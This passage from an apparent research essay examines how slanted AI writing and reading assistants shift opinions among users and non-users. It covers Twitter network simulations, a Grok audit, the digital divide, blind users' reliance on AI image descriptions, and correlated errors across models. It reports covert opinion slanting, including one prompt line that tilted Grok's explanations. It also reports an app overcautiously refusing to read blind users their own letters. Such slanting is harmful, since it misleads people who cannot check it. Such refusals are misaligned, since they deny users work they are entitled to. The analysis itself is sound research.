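These tests involved no writers who could reject an edit. For *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs on political proposals. They gave each participant an AI version to edit until it reflected the participant's opinion. Participants changed the AI's text only 23 percent of the time, and in 63 percent of cases they preferred it to what they had written. In a follow-up study, a warning that AI tends to make opinions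 look more extreme made no reliable difference to either figure.

Röttger and colleagues then tested the step that matters most for non-users, whether AI-assisted writing sways the people who read it. Nearly 8,000 other people read the paragraphs without being told that an AI might have been involved. On a 100-point scale, AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers' opinions 1.4 points further than the writers' own paragraphs did. The difference was 2.9 points when the AI had distorted the writer's image most, and was not significant when the distortion was small. Readers could therefore be affected without using a chatbot themselves. However, each effect comes from one paragraph by a stranger, and the study does not show how long it lasts or whether readers pass it on.

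The experiment also casts doubt on the model's linear edit, which pulls every opinion towards ν and so brings opinions closer together. Röttger and colleagues found that AI assistance made writers on average look more extreme, by 4.5 points out of 100, and more confident. If edits push supporters and opponents outwards by the same amount, the two camps move apart but the average may not change. That would hardly affect a referendum but could matter a good deal for a protest. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) found both patterns among simulated agents that had to put their beliefs into words for one another. GPT models exaggerated opinions on both sides, whereas a Llama model shifted all of them downwards.

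### Simulations on the Twitter network

Tsirtsis and colleagues dropped the assumption that everyone uses the AI and ran their model on a real network of 81,306 Twitter users and about 1.8 million follower links. They replaced the linear edit with curves fitted to how the Gemma model had changed posts on each topic. At the start of each run, they picked a random share of users as AI adopters. The AI edited all of the adopters' posts and no one else's.

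In the abortion simulation, 40 percent of users initially leaned in favour, and average stubbornness was 0.3. Without AI, average opinion stayed against abortion. With more adopters, it moved further in favour, the direction of the model's bias. Across topics, a larger bias in the edits went with a larger shift in the same direction. Networks from Facebook and Google Plus gave similar results.

They then held adoption at 60 percent and varied how stubborn people were and how many leaned in favour at the start. The long-run shift on abortion was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. The shift was largest when people were least stubborn, and when initial opinion was almost evenly split and the AI sided with the minority.

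The amplification factor of 8.9 is the top of a range, and it depends on people being very impressionable. In the linear model, even the gentlest edit can be amplified that much only if λ is about 0.1 or less, meaning people give at least about nine tenths of the weight to what others say. With the λ of 0.3 and m of 0.8 used above, the factor is 1.6. The fitted curves are not linear and can behave differently, but their amplification also weakened as stubbornness rose. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* reports the same dependence. Groups of agents with no attachment to their first opinions amplified a lopsided distortion into a confident and wrong consensus, while groups of stubborn agents running on the same models damped most of it.

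In another version of the simulation, people became less likely to use the AI as their opinions grew stronger. The more readily people with strong opinions gave up the AI, the further average opinion moved in the AI's direction. Tsirtsis and colleagues do not explain this result, which is the reverse of the linear model, in which fewer users always means a smaller shift. This suggests that the effect of non-use may depend on who the non-users are.

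### When the AI explains posts to their readers

X's "Explain this post" button, where Tsirtsis and colleagues found the pro-life slant, changes how readers interpret a post without altering the post itself. They gave Grok 78 tweets about abortion, half pro-choice and half pro-life, with the instructions that X had published, and collected 1,170 statements of context. Of the statements about pro-choice tweets, 35 percent supported the tweet and 10 percent opposed it. Of those about pro-life tweets, more than half supported the tweet and 4 percent opposed it. After accounting for repeated answers about the same tweets, they estimated the gap in support at 24 percentage points.

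The slant came from a guideline to provide "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary". Without it, neither the gap in support nor the smaller gap in opposition was statistically significant. The tweets date from 2016 and cover one topic, so the figures may not hold for the feature as a whole. But the audit shows a platform can create a slant of this size with one sentence that does not mention abortion.

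Readers see Grok's context only if they press the button. The same invented population as before can show how much this protects those who don't. If half of the people read every post through an AI with m = 0.8 and nobody uses it to write, average opinion again moves 0.189 of the distance to ν, but users move 0.246 and non-users 0.132, so s is about 0.54. Moving the AI from writing to reading therefore leaves the total unchanged and partly protects non-users, while users move further. Private advice from a chatbot is closer to the reading case, because it changes what the user thinks and reaches other people only through what the user says afterwards.

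### Close-knit communities

All these calculations assume that users and non-users mix thoroughly, which they don't in real societies. Suppose half the population uses the AI for writing, but users and non-users each get 90 percent of what they hear from their own group. With the same λ and m, users move 0.265 of the distance to ν and non-users only 0.078, which makes s about 0.29. This separation protects non-users quite well but protects the population as a whole much less. The population average moves 0.171 instead of 0.189, because users now hear more edited posts from one another. Even if the two groups never spoke, the average would move 0.159.

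A community may also respond differently because its members think alike. In *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*, Grisold and Schneider (2026) used language models as the participants in 50,000 simulated group discussions. The discussions covered 50 controversial statements, such as one about whether parents should have the right to genetically modify their unborn children. In each of seven rounds, a simulated person heard another member's rating and reasons, and in most set-ups an AI's as well, then gave a new rating on a five-point scale. Some groups had four very similar people, and others had seven more varied ones.

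An AI instructed to be neutral changed the final ratings by 0.069 points on average in the varied groups and by 0.123 in the similar ones. Grisold and Schneider suggest that similar people push one another towards extremes, so a neutral AI has more to correct. In a varied group, people already hear other views, so one more adds little.

The simulation gives only weak support for the idea that a close-knit village or congregation is easy to sway once an AI gets in. The result is for neutral AI, so it may not apply to a slanted channel. When the AI was instructed to disagree with people but knew nothing about them, its effect was nearly the same in both kinds of group, 0.128 points in the similar groups and 0.123 in the varied ones. The groups also differed in size, so similarity may not fully explain the result. And because the researchers measured the size of each change and ignored its direction,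 chance alone produces some apparent effect, probably more in the smaller groups.

Everyone in the AI discussions consulted the AI, so the simulation has no non-users. In a community with little internet access, one member in ten might write with AI help, perhaps a teacher or a local official. If its members mostly talk to each other, the first row of the table applies, and opinion moves 14 percent as far as it would if they all used the AI. That figure assumes the AI users have no more influence than anyone else, so opinion would move further if one of them were a teacher everybody listens to.

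### What the models leave out

The results of these models depend heavily on stubbornness, which nobody has measured for the people and topics in question. Tsirtsis and colleagues cite studies that tested the Friedkin–Johnsen model on small groups, book clubs and the negotiations for the 2015 Paris climate agreement. People in such settings talk at length and have reasons to listen to each other, while a Twitter user scrolling past a stranger's post probably gives it far less weight. If λ is 0.8 instead of 0.3, non-users still move as far as users, but full use of the AI moves average opinion only 0.048 of the distance to ν, and use by half the population moves it only 0.024.

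Non-users in the Twitter simulations post without AI help on the same platform as everyone else, so the simulations leave out people with no internet connection. These people mostly hear from users face to face or by telephone, where no AI edits the words, so AI influence has to reach them through what users have come to believe. This is closer to the original two-step flow, and s is likely to be lower than in the simulations.

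The models also assume that people give an edited post the same weight as any other. Röttger and colleagues' readers did not know that an AI might be involved, and people are generally poor at spotting AI text without a label. Readers who did know might discount what they read or turn against it, and s could then fall to zero or below. This distrust might spread to unedited posts, and non-users would then lose some of their influence along with everyone else.

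The network also does not change in response to the AI, although it might. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) reports an experiment that randomly assigned AI message suggestions to small groups of real people. As the title indicates, the suggestions could make the groups less divided by opinion. If AI help leads people to keep talking to those they disagree with, users and non-users may also mix more, which would weaken the protection non-users get from moving in separate circles.

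The obvious test would be to put people into groups, vary the share who use a slanted AI, and measure how far the non-users' views shift. Both the network-segregation experiment and Grisold and Schneider's simulation leave varying rates of use to future work. Tsirtsis and colleagues also call for a large study of users on a real platform. The models can show how s might come close to 1, but measuring its actual value requires observing spillovers in real populations.

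## The case that being outside is exclusion, not protection

The models so far treat all non-users alike, but researchers on the digital divide start with why people are non-users. Neither a retired professor who finds chatbots tedious nor a farm worker who can't afford a phone uses chatbots, but they will probably not cope equally well when a neighbour passes on a false claim or an official acts on a chatbot's advice. In this view, many people are non-users because they lack money, skills or an interface they can use, and the same shortages leave them with fewer ways to check what they hear, so counting them as a defence means relying on their disadvantage.

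### Three levels of divide

The term "digital divide" dates from the United States in the mid-1990s. Early researchers mostly meant physical access to a computer and an internet connection, according to van Dijk's *Digital Divide* (2017). In 2002 Eszter Hargittai drew attention to a "second-level divide" in skills among people who were already online, and others added differences in what people used the internet for. The third level concerns what people get out of it. Van Deursen and Helsper concluded in *The Third-Level Digital Divide* (2015) that the internet benefited people of higher social status more, and that the difference lay in what they achieved with it rather than in how extensively they used it. The London School of Economics (LSE, 2016) listed disabled people, carers, and retired or unemployed people among those who gained least.

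Only the first level of the digital divide puts a person outside a channel. Someone who can open a chatbot but can't judge its answers is still directly exposed to any slant in them, and so is someone who uses it every day but gains little. There is some evidence of a second-level divide in AI use. *Who Uses Artificial Intelligence and Who Resists?* (Ford and Ford, 2026) describes a survey of 1,000 British and American adults by Bassignana, Curry and Hovy, who also collected 6,482 of their prompts. People of higher status used chatbots more for writing, coding and data analysis, while people of lower status used them more for entertainment and general knowledge. A question about the world leaves more room for a slanted answer than a request to fix a spreadsheet, so lower-status users may be more exposed each time they use a chatbot.

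Van Dijk describes a loop in which inequalities between groups, such as rich and poor or able-bodied and disabled, give people unequal resources. This leads to unequal access to digital technology and then to unequal participation in society, which widens the original inequalities. For example, a job-seeker who can't afford an internet connection can miss vacancies, stay poor and remain unable to afford one.

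The last part of the loop has the weakest support. By van Dijk's account, until about 2005 researchers mainly correlated access with income, age and education, and either ignored the effects of access or "simply assumed" that people without it would be worse off. When a later Dutch survey asked people what they had gained from being online, they mentioned jobs, lower prices, new friends and a political party to vote for. But a non-user can find a party to vote for in a newspaper, so these answers don't show what non-users missed.

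### Four ways to be outside

Sally Wyatt, a sociologist of technology, objected to treating every non-user as deprived. *Non-Users Also Matter* (Wyatt, 2003) classifies non-users by whether they ever used the technology and whether they chose to stay away. The examples below apply this classification to AI.

| | By choice | Not by choice |
|---|---|---|
| Never used it | *Resisters*, such as a novelist who never wanted a chatbot | *Excluded*, such as a villager with no mobile coverage |
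| Used it and stopped | *Rejecters*, such as an accountant who gave up after it invented figures | *Expelled*, such as a worker who loses access along with a job |

The last group is easy to overlook because surveys that measure only current use count it with the others. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Understanding low and discontinued internet use amongst young people in Britain* describes young people who used the internet little or had stopped using it, many of whom were dealing with homelessness, unemployment or bullying. They saw the internet as a normal and necessary part of life and were often willing to try it again.

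The best evidence on whether people choose not to use AI comes from a US Census Bureau survey that Ford and Ford analysed. Among 7,209 adults, 39.2 percent of those in the lowest income band lived in a household where someone had used AI in the past two months, compared with 76.3 percent in the highest. The figure was 41.9 percent for people who had not been to college and 79.7 percent for those with a graduate degree. These gaps fit van Dijk's loop, but 32.4 percent of the non-users who answered yes or no said they had actively opted out of AI. Age and income made little difference to whether they had opted out. Women were more likely to have done so, and members of racial minorities less likely.

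About a fifth of the non-users gave no clear answer. If none of them had opted out, the share who did falls to roughly a quarter. Not all of the rest were excluded, since some had probably just never had a reason to try AI. In a survey of 100,000 Danish workers by Humlum and Vestergaard, which Ford and Ford cite, telling people what ChatGPT could do changed their beliefs but had little effect on whether they used it. However, employers' restrictions were one of the main barriers to use, and a worker whose employer forbids a tool has not chosen to avoid it.

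People's own accounts of why they are offline may not settle the matter either. The Benton Institute's *What do you mean, you don't use the Internet?* reports that offline people increasingly mention a lack of interest or skills as well as cost. It also describes a stigma attached to being offline, and telling an interviewer that you aren't interested is easier than admitting that you don't know how.

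### Are excluded people easier to steer?

On this view, people with fewer resources are less able to check a claim. The Australian Digital Inclusion Index (2025), a national survey, found that older people and disabled people scored particularly low on a set of skills that includes knowing how to check whether information is trustworthy. It warns that people with weak digital skills may gain less from AI while being more vulnerable to scams and misleading content.

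These scores are based on people's ratings of their own skills, which can be inaccurate. Van Dijk notes that men rated their digital skills higher than women did, but performance tests found no difference. In those tests, education mattered most. Younger people were better at operating the technology, but older people who could operate it did better at tasks that depend on content, such as finding information. A pensioner who has never used a chatbot may therefore still be good at judging whether a rumour is true.

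The argument is more convincing about the decisions AI makes about people than about its influence on their beliefs. Contesting a refused loan takes time, phone calls and sometimes a lawyer, which is easier for people with money. Not using AI doesn't protect people who meet it "as subjects rather than users" (Ragnet, 2026), such as an asylum seeker whose claim an AI system assesses.

If excluded people are easier to sway, spillover is larger for them than for people who stay away by choice. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 51 percent of a population are non-users, and that a third of these chose to be. Suppose also that those who chose move 0.2 times as far as users, because they have good sources of their own, and that the others move 0.8 times as far. These two multipliers are invented. Those who chose then reduce the population's average shift by 0.17 × 0.8 = 13.6 percent, and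 the others reduce it by 0.34 × 0.2 = 6.8 percent. The total reduction is about 20 percent, rather than the 51 percent expected from a simple count of non-users, and two thirds of it comes from the smaller group.

Nobody has measured spillover separately for people who are excluded from chatbots and people who refuse them, and it could be greater among those who refuse. A very poor, remote village may have so little contact with chatbot users that hardly any influence reaches it, while someone in a city who refuses to use a chatbot may work all day among colleagues who do. Poverty increases spillover only if it makes people depend on a chatbot user, such as a nephew who looks things up for the family, and leaves them nobody else to ask.

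### Who bears the cost

Even if excluded people do limit the damage, they never agreed to this arrangement, as defenders of the security argument already had to concede. A society that relies on exclusion also has a reason to preserve it, because each village that gets a connection, and each interface that becomes usable for blind people, would count as a loss of safety.

Using non-users as a comparison group does them no harm if pollsters simply interview people who happen to be offline. The objection applies if people are left offline so that pollsters have someone to interview. That would be like running a drug trial without consent and with no plan to end it, whereas patients in a drug trial's control group agree to take part, and doctors can stop the trial if the drug clearly works.

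How much excluded people lose depends on how much AI would help them, which the argument tends to take for granted. Someone who never used a badly slanted chatbot may be better off. *The AI Quagmire* (Silverman, Whistler and colleagues, 2026), a survey for the American Foundation for the Blind, found that 56 percent of those who used AI at work thought it made their job easier and 44 percent thought it made it harder. The average loss from exclusion may therefore be modest, although it can be large for a blind person who has no other private way to read a letter.

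Wyatt's own life is a good counterexample to the claim that non-users are deprived. In a 1999 conference talk, *They came, they surfed, they went back to the beach* (Wyatt, 2000), she said that she could drive and afford a car but had never owned one. Other people tended to see this as a sign of deprivation, but she thought it saved her money, time and stress. She asked researchers to stop treating non-use as "a deficiency to be remedied".

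But she could live this way because London had buses and an underground railway. Other people's cars still slowed her bus and polluted the air she breathed. She also pointed out that cars bring motorways and out-of-town shops, so the more people drive, the less room is left for those who don't. The same could happen with AI. Refusing to use a chatbot is easy while the tax office still answers the phone and the library still has a librarian, but both services cost money to keep.

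If people chose not to use AI and had good alternatives, a society could thus get the protection described in the security argument without depriving anyone. The protection would also be better than exclusion provides, if the invented figures above are roughly right. Alternatives such as a staffed library would also give chatbot users a place to check an answer, which exclusion does not.

Whole communities can also set terms for a technology instead of accepting or refusing it outright. In Kenya, Malawi and the Philippines, Ragnet saw traditional authorities make rules for collecting voice data, women's health committees decide who could see a system's output, and village courts settle disputes about technology. She adds that only communities with some bargaining power can do this, and that many have none.

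### Disabled people outside the channel

Disabled people are a common example of exclusion in this literature, and on average they do use AI less. In the Australian Digital Inclusion Index, based on a 2024 survey, 33.9 percent of disabled people had recently used generative AI, compared with 45.6 percent of all Australians. Age probably explains some of this gap, since disabled people are older on average and only 15.5 percent of Australians aged 65 to 74 had used it. Cost may also contribute. Good Things Australia's *What research tells us about digital inclusion for people with disability* (2026) reports that 21 percent of disabled people need a computer or smartphone they can't afford, compared with 11 percent nationally.

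Others have a device but can't use the interface. Many blind people use a screen reader, which reads the screen aloud. *I Don't Trust it, but I Use it* (Johnson, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which screen-reader users found parts of AI interfaces inaccessible, and other work in which the reliance on text was a barrier for neurodivergent people. Speaking to the system doesn't solve the problem for everyone. In Silverman and colleagues' survey, a participant who stutters said that the voice assistant treats a long pause as the end of the command.

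That survey covered 1,070 disabled and 665 non-disabled Americans in 2025. Ten percent of the disabled participants had run into an accessibility barrier while learning to use AI, compared with 4 percent of the non-disabled participants. The most common barriers were videos they couldn't follow, material that was too hard to understand and training that required a mouse. One blind or low-vision participant's school ran a training session entirely on a screen at the front of the room. The true figures are probably higher, because the survey included only people who already used AI, which left out anyone whom a barrier had stopped from using it. Nearly three quarters of the participants also had at least a bachelor's degree.

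Automated job tests also caused trouble for applicants with impaired sight. One had to take an English test that warned against having other programs open, so the applicant closed the screen reader and hired a friend to click the buttons. Another had to rely on ChatGPT to describe the pictures in a reasoning test, but the descriptions kept changing, and the applicant did not get the job.

### Disabled people who depend on AI

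Low average use can hide heavy use by some people. *The digital divide shifts to differences in usage* (van Deursen and van Dijk, 2013) found that disabled people in the Netherlands spent more of their spare time online than employed people did. In a survey by Silverman and colleagues, 44 percent of disabled AI users used AI to describe images or read printed text aloud, compared with 26 percent of non-disabled AI users.

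Many disabled people who use AI do not do so entirely by choice. Johnson and colleagues held seven focus groups with 20 people who had various disabilities. Participants valued the independence that AI gave them, but many distrusted it and kept using it because they needed to. The researchers use the term "accessibility tax" for the money, time spent checking output and personal data that disabled users give up to use AI. Some people are outside a channel against their will, and Wyatt's question about choice also applies to those who are inside because they have no good alternative.

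Dependence of this kind probably increases exposure. Many users in Velez and colleagues' experiment never encountered the covert argument because their conversations gave the chatbot no opportunity to raise it. A blind voter who has an AI read out every letter, leaflet and ballot guide gives it that opportunity on every subject they cover. If the system described one party's leaflets a little more warmly than another's, the voter could not check by looking at them, as a sighted reader could. No published experiment has tested this, so the size of the effect is unknown, but it would fall on people who, judging by averages, are among the least exposed.

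Giving up the AI can also mean giving up privacy, since the usual alternative is another person. When Silverman and colleagues asked blind and low-vision users of these tools how they would rather have sensitive papers read, 60 percent preferred an AI to a human reader, provided that it neither saved nor shared the images. If the images went to a technology company, only 16 percent preferred the AI.

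The company also decides what its system will read. In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026), 20 blind and low-vision people used an app that described their photographs and answered questions about them. The app refused to read some participants the names and addresses on their own letters, but read another participant the full text of a letter with details of his salary. The researchers trace such refusals to safety decisions by the model's developers. A developer who changed those rules could change what thousands of blind people can read, all at the same time.

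### Checking a picture without seeing it

Participants used that app, which ran on OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o, for two weeks and sent in 551 diary entries. Its initial descriptions scored an average of 2.9 out of 3 for accuracy. But of the 549 follow-up questions it could have answered, it got 22.2 percent wrong or partly wrong, rising to 34.6 percent for questions about text and graphics. Many of these errors were hard to notice, such as a dose of 100 mg instead of 200 mg or a wrong cooking time. When one participant asked whether some cheese had blue mould on it, the app said no, but a friend nearby could see the mould.

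Participants, all experienced users of such tools, still rated the app's trustworthiness at 3.76 out of 5 on average. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes of this sort, but people may check less often as a result, and the remaining errors will be no easier to detect.

Silverman and colleagues found a similar pattern on a larger scale. Disabled users were more likely than others to call AI image descriptions "mostly accurate" (56 percent to 46), but less likely to say the same of captions of speech (51 percent to 59). The researchers suggest that disabled people can detect errors more easily in captions than in image descriptions. Perhaps this is because a garbled caption stops making sense mid-conversation, while an image description that gives the wrong dose sounds as plausible as a correct one.

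One person in the survey photographed a tube of ointment and asked for the directions. The AI replied with instructions to chew four tablets twice a day, which were so absurd that they did no harm. A deliberate slant would more likely resemble the wrong dose, because its designer would want it to sound plausible.

Blind users check AI-generated image descriptions by retaking the photograph from another angle, running it through several apps, or using touch and smell, according to *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (Chen, Iyer and Pavel, 2025). They also notice when something doesn't fit, such as an accordion in a kitchen. When a mistake would be serious, they often ask a sighted person. These methods take time, and touch doesn't help with a picture on a website.

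Tools meant to help people check AI can also be unusable for disabled people. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026), which concerns blind people who make 3D models, points out that some systems explain their answers with heatmaps, coloured overlays showing which parts of an image the system relied on. A blind person can't use these. It also cites disabled researchers who documented their own use of AI for accessibility and found that the source material, the AI's output or the means of checking it was often inaccessible.

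### A choice of channels

Disabled people's organisations do not generally argue that their members should avoid AI or rely on it alone. The American Foundation for the Blind wants every AI platform to be fully accessible. It also recommends ways for blind users to confirm image descriptions and an easy switch to a human agent when sensitive information is involved, and it says AI may assist human accessibility experts but should not replace them. Virtual Ability (2026), a disability organisation, welcomes ChatGPT as a way to lower barriers but advises its readers not to rely on AI instead of doctors, specialists and other people who could help.

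Many disabled people also want a part in designing these systems. *Disabled people urge role in AI design to improve access* (Tarre, 2026) reports on a British poll of 1,032 disabled adults for the Business Disability Forum. In the poll, 40 percent chose involving disabled people in design and testing as a key way to make AI more accessible, more than chose any other answer.

These demands suggest measuring resilience by the number of people who, on a matter important to them, can reach a second source that doesn't share the first one's faults, without spending more money or effort than they can spare, rather than by the number of non-users. That would include a resister with a good library nearby and a blind user with three apps and a helpful neighbour, but not a villager with only one radio station or someone who asks one chatbot everything. Access to a second source depends largely on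 what other people build and pay for. Rosita Scerbo, who contributed to Imagining the Digital Future's *The Great Divide* (2026), similarly calls resilience "a social and structural condition".

Chen and colleagues tested the effect of a second source by building a tool that sends an image to three AI models, three times each, and summarises where the nine descriptions agree and disagree. Fifteen blind and low-vision people tried it. With the tool, they identified 4.9 times as many unreliable claims as with a single description, and judged the descriptions less reliable. Fourteen of the 15 preferred seeing the variations. The summary was important because a screen reader reads text from beginning to end, so comparing nine long descriptions by ear would be exhausting.

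The study was small, and its participants already used AI descriptions regularly. Its result still bears directly on the dispute with the security view, because these people became better at catching errors by using more AI. However, the method reveals errors only when the models disagree. If all three misread a label in the same way, the summary will show that they agree.

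## The case that variety among AI systems matters more than non-use

Blind users caught more errors in image descriptions when Chen and colleagues showed them the output of three models instead of one. The fourth view generalises from results like this. It holds that people are safest when they can compare several sources with different faults, and that some of those sources may well be AI systems. The argument depends on whether rival AI systems have different faults.

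### When the better algorithm makes everyone worse off

*Algorithmic monoculture* means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The debate about software monoculture focused on sudden failures, but Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a shared algorithm can do harm even without such failures.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. They choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked applicant still available. A firm can use its own evaluator, whose mistakes are independent of the other firm's, or an algorithm that makes fewer mistakes but gives both firms the same ranking.

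An invented example shows how this can go badly. Two firms each hire one of three applicants, who are worth 10, 4 and 0 to a firm. Evaluators usually rank the three correctly but sometimes put the best applicant last. A firm's own evaluator makes this mistake 20 percent of the time, and the algorithm makes it 8 percent of the time. If both firms use their own evaluators, the best applicant goes unhired only when both evaluators make the mistake, or 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent of the time. If both use the algorithm, one mistake is enough, so the best applicant goes unhired 8 percent of the time. The table gives a firm's average gain.

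| The firm uses | Its rival uses its own evaluator | Its rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Its own evaluator | 6.80 | 6.56 |
| The algorithm | 7.28 | 6.60 |

Each firm gains by choosing the algorithm, whatever its rival does. So both choose it, and each ends up with 6.60 instead of 6.80. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's journey slower.

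Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem needs two conditions. First, when two independent rankings disagree about the best applicant, each ranking's first choice must be better on average than its second choice. Second, a firm that hires after another must do better when the other firm's ranking is less accurate. If both conditions hold, then however good the firms' own evaluators are, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms would rationally adopt even though it would leave them jointly worse off. The conditions hold in several standard models of ranking but not in all, and the loss can be small. In one case they worked out, it was about 4 percent.

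People deciding what to believe can overlook things together, just as employers competing for applicants can. If a chatbot leaves out an important fact, everyone who relies on it alone will miss that fact. If people use different sources, some will probably find it and can tell the others. Conversations that spread a slant to non-users can therefore also spread corrections to users, provided that somebody has a correction to pass on.

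Raghavan has since become less worried about monoculture. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that human evaluators also share mistakes, such as overrating attractive applicants and underrating those with a foreign accent. They expect competition to limit the damage, because a firm that looks for new information can hire good people its rivals overlook. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) similarly concludes that monoculture poses no grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring market it models.

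A single algorithm can also combine many sources. In simulations with 1,000 applicants, Hedden and Raghavan averaged all the firms' independent estimates into one score that every firm used. This led to better hires than letting each firm use its own estimate, because every decision drew on all the information.

These replies are less reassuring about influence. Averaging removes accidental errors, but the owner of a pooled chatbot, or an employee acting alone, could change everybody's answers from one place. Competition may also do less to correct a slant than to correct bad hiring, because people notice a bad hire more easily than a drift in their own opinions.

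Hedden and Raghavan accept the objection that a monoculture may stop exploring, which they consider perhaps the most compelling. They simulated 1,000 people who took turns choosing between two options, each picking whichever had produced better results so far. The group failed to identify the better option more often when everyone could see all earlier results than when it was split into groups that shared no results. When results were shared, an early run of bad luck could put everyone off the better option, while separate groups were unlikely to all have the same bad luck.

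### Do rival systems make the same mistakes?

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Comparing overall accuracy would reveal little about variety, since two good models will agree on most questions because both are right. Across 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options, pairs of models gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with a third for random guessing. In a larger collection of 349 models, the figure was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance.

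The figure was only 2 to 7 percentage points higher for models from the same company. More accurate models were also more likely to make the same errors, even when they came from different companies, so competition to build the best model may be making the leading systems more alike.

Some of this agreement may come from the questions, since a plausible wrong answer can mislead models that have nothing else in common, just as it misleads people. But users get the same wrong answer whatever the reason. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions and found that those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model, even though for 98.4 percent of questions at least one model gave the right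 answer.

Choosing models from different families (lines of models from different developers) may do little to reduce the errors they share. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested pairs drawn from 15 models in five families, using simple classifiers to infer from each model's internal activity whether it treated a claim as true. With one type of classifier, the correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families. (A correlation is 0 when errors are unrelated and 1 when they always occur together.) But the share of false claims that both models treated as true was only slightly lower across families, at 8.9 percent compared with 9.8 percent within a family. With another type of classifier, it was higher across families, at 8.9 percent compared with 8.4 percent. How often two models share an error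 also depends on how often each one errs, so a less accurate model from another family can be a worse check than a more accurate one from the same family.

A political slant rarely shows up as a wrong answer on a test, so open-ended answers are more relevant here. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, reports that the "Artificial Hivemind" paper by Jiang and colleagues (2025) found strikingly similar answers to open-ended tasks within and across model families. Kim and colleagues cite work by Wenger and Kenett in which different models' responses to creative tasks were much more alike than different people's responses. These results fit Tsirtsis and colleagues' finding that models from different families shift people's posts in similar directions.

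There is also evidence that AI models differ. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of 19 models by Buyl and colleagues, who found that models reflect the ideology of their creators. A deliberate edit, like the one to Grok's prompt, is even less likely to be common to all systems.

Whether variety protects more than non-use depends on where the bias comes from. Suppose that in one country 49 percent of people use the same chatbot and the rest use none, while in another everyone uses a chatbot but five companies have equal shares. A secret edit by one company reaches 49 percent of people in the first country and 20 percent in the second. A bias that all chatbots have picked up from the same internet text reaches 49 percent in the first country and everyone in the second.

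Real markets are less evenly divided than this. Because 44 percent of US adults use ChatGPT, an edit to that one system would reach nearly as many people as a bias common to all chatbots, even though people can choose rivals.

### How many independent sources?

Statisticians can estimate how much independent information a set of similar sources contains. For n sources whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the effective number of independent sources is

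n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

The formula comes from averaging. The average of n unrelated estimates has 1/n of the variance of a single estimate, because their errors partly cancel out. If each pair of errors has a positive correlation ρ, less cancels out, and the variance is [1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n of a single estimate's. The effective number is the number of unrelated estimates whose average would be equally reliable.

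Five systems with a correlation of 0.6 count as 5/(1 + 4 × 0.6), or about 1.5 independent sources. Consulting more systems barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which is about 1.67 here.

The right value of ρ depends on the task. Kim and colleagues' 60 percent counts only matching wrong answers, so it is not a correlation of 0.6. When they had models rate how well CVs fitted job descriptions, the models' errors had a correlation of about 0.65, which would make five systems count as 1.4 independent ones. Gorbett and colleagues' cross-family figure of 0.26 would make five systems count as 2.5.

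Kohli applied the formula to nine models from seven families. The models had to judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent models. Their majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single model. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1 percent of the time, whereas nine independent models of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong. In each of the three most closely correlated pairs, the two models came from different companies.

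The effective number describes errors that vary from question to question. Averaging doesn't reduce a constant slant that all the systems share. If five chatbots each describe a proposal 3 points too favourably, someone who consults all five still gets a description that is 3 points too favourable, and the chatbots' agreement may make it more convincing.

### Relying on AI only in part

People can also get variety by combining AI with other people's opinions. In *Quantifying the Impact of Large Language Models on Collective Opinion Dynamics*, Li, Su and colleagues (2023) simulated populations containing non-users, people who relied partly on a language model, and people who relied on it fully.

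Opinions in their model range from −1 to 1. At each step, non-users move towards the average opinion of those neighbours whose opinions are within a set threshold of their own. Partial users do the same but also listen to the AI if its opinion is within the threshold. Full users adopt the AI's opinion and ignore everyone else. The AI's opinion never changes.

When everyone relied partly on the AI, opinions ended up with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.370, compared with 0.267 when nobody used it. Li and colleagues base their claim that partial reliance produces 38.6 percent more diversity on this difference. When everyone relied fully on the AI, the standard deviation was zero, which follows from the rules.

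The AI probably increases the spread of opinions because its own opinion stays fixed. Without it, neighbours' opinions average out towards the middle. An AI with an opinion of 0.8 pulls the people within its reach towards 0.8, while the others stay nearer the middle, so the two groups move apart. In line with this, Li and colleagues found the least spread when the AI's opinion was 0, the average starting opinion, and more as it approached either extreme.

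Such diversity does not show that a population is protected from AI influence, because that influence can widen the spread of opinion. This happens when a slanted AI moves half the people from the middle of the scale to one end and the rest stay where they were.

Li and colleagues also report that diversity was highest when about 23 percent of the population were non-users, 71 percent partial users and 6 percent full users, a ratio of about 4:12:1. This result comes from a different measure, the number of separate clusters of opinion, and from a threshold of 0, at which people listen to nobody who disagrees with them. Partial users then ignore the AI too and behave like non-users, so the ratio is not a good argument for partial reliance. Measured by standard deviation, diversity peaked at 37 percent non-users, 31 percent partial users and 32 percent full users.

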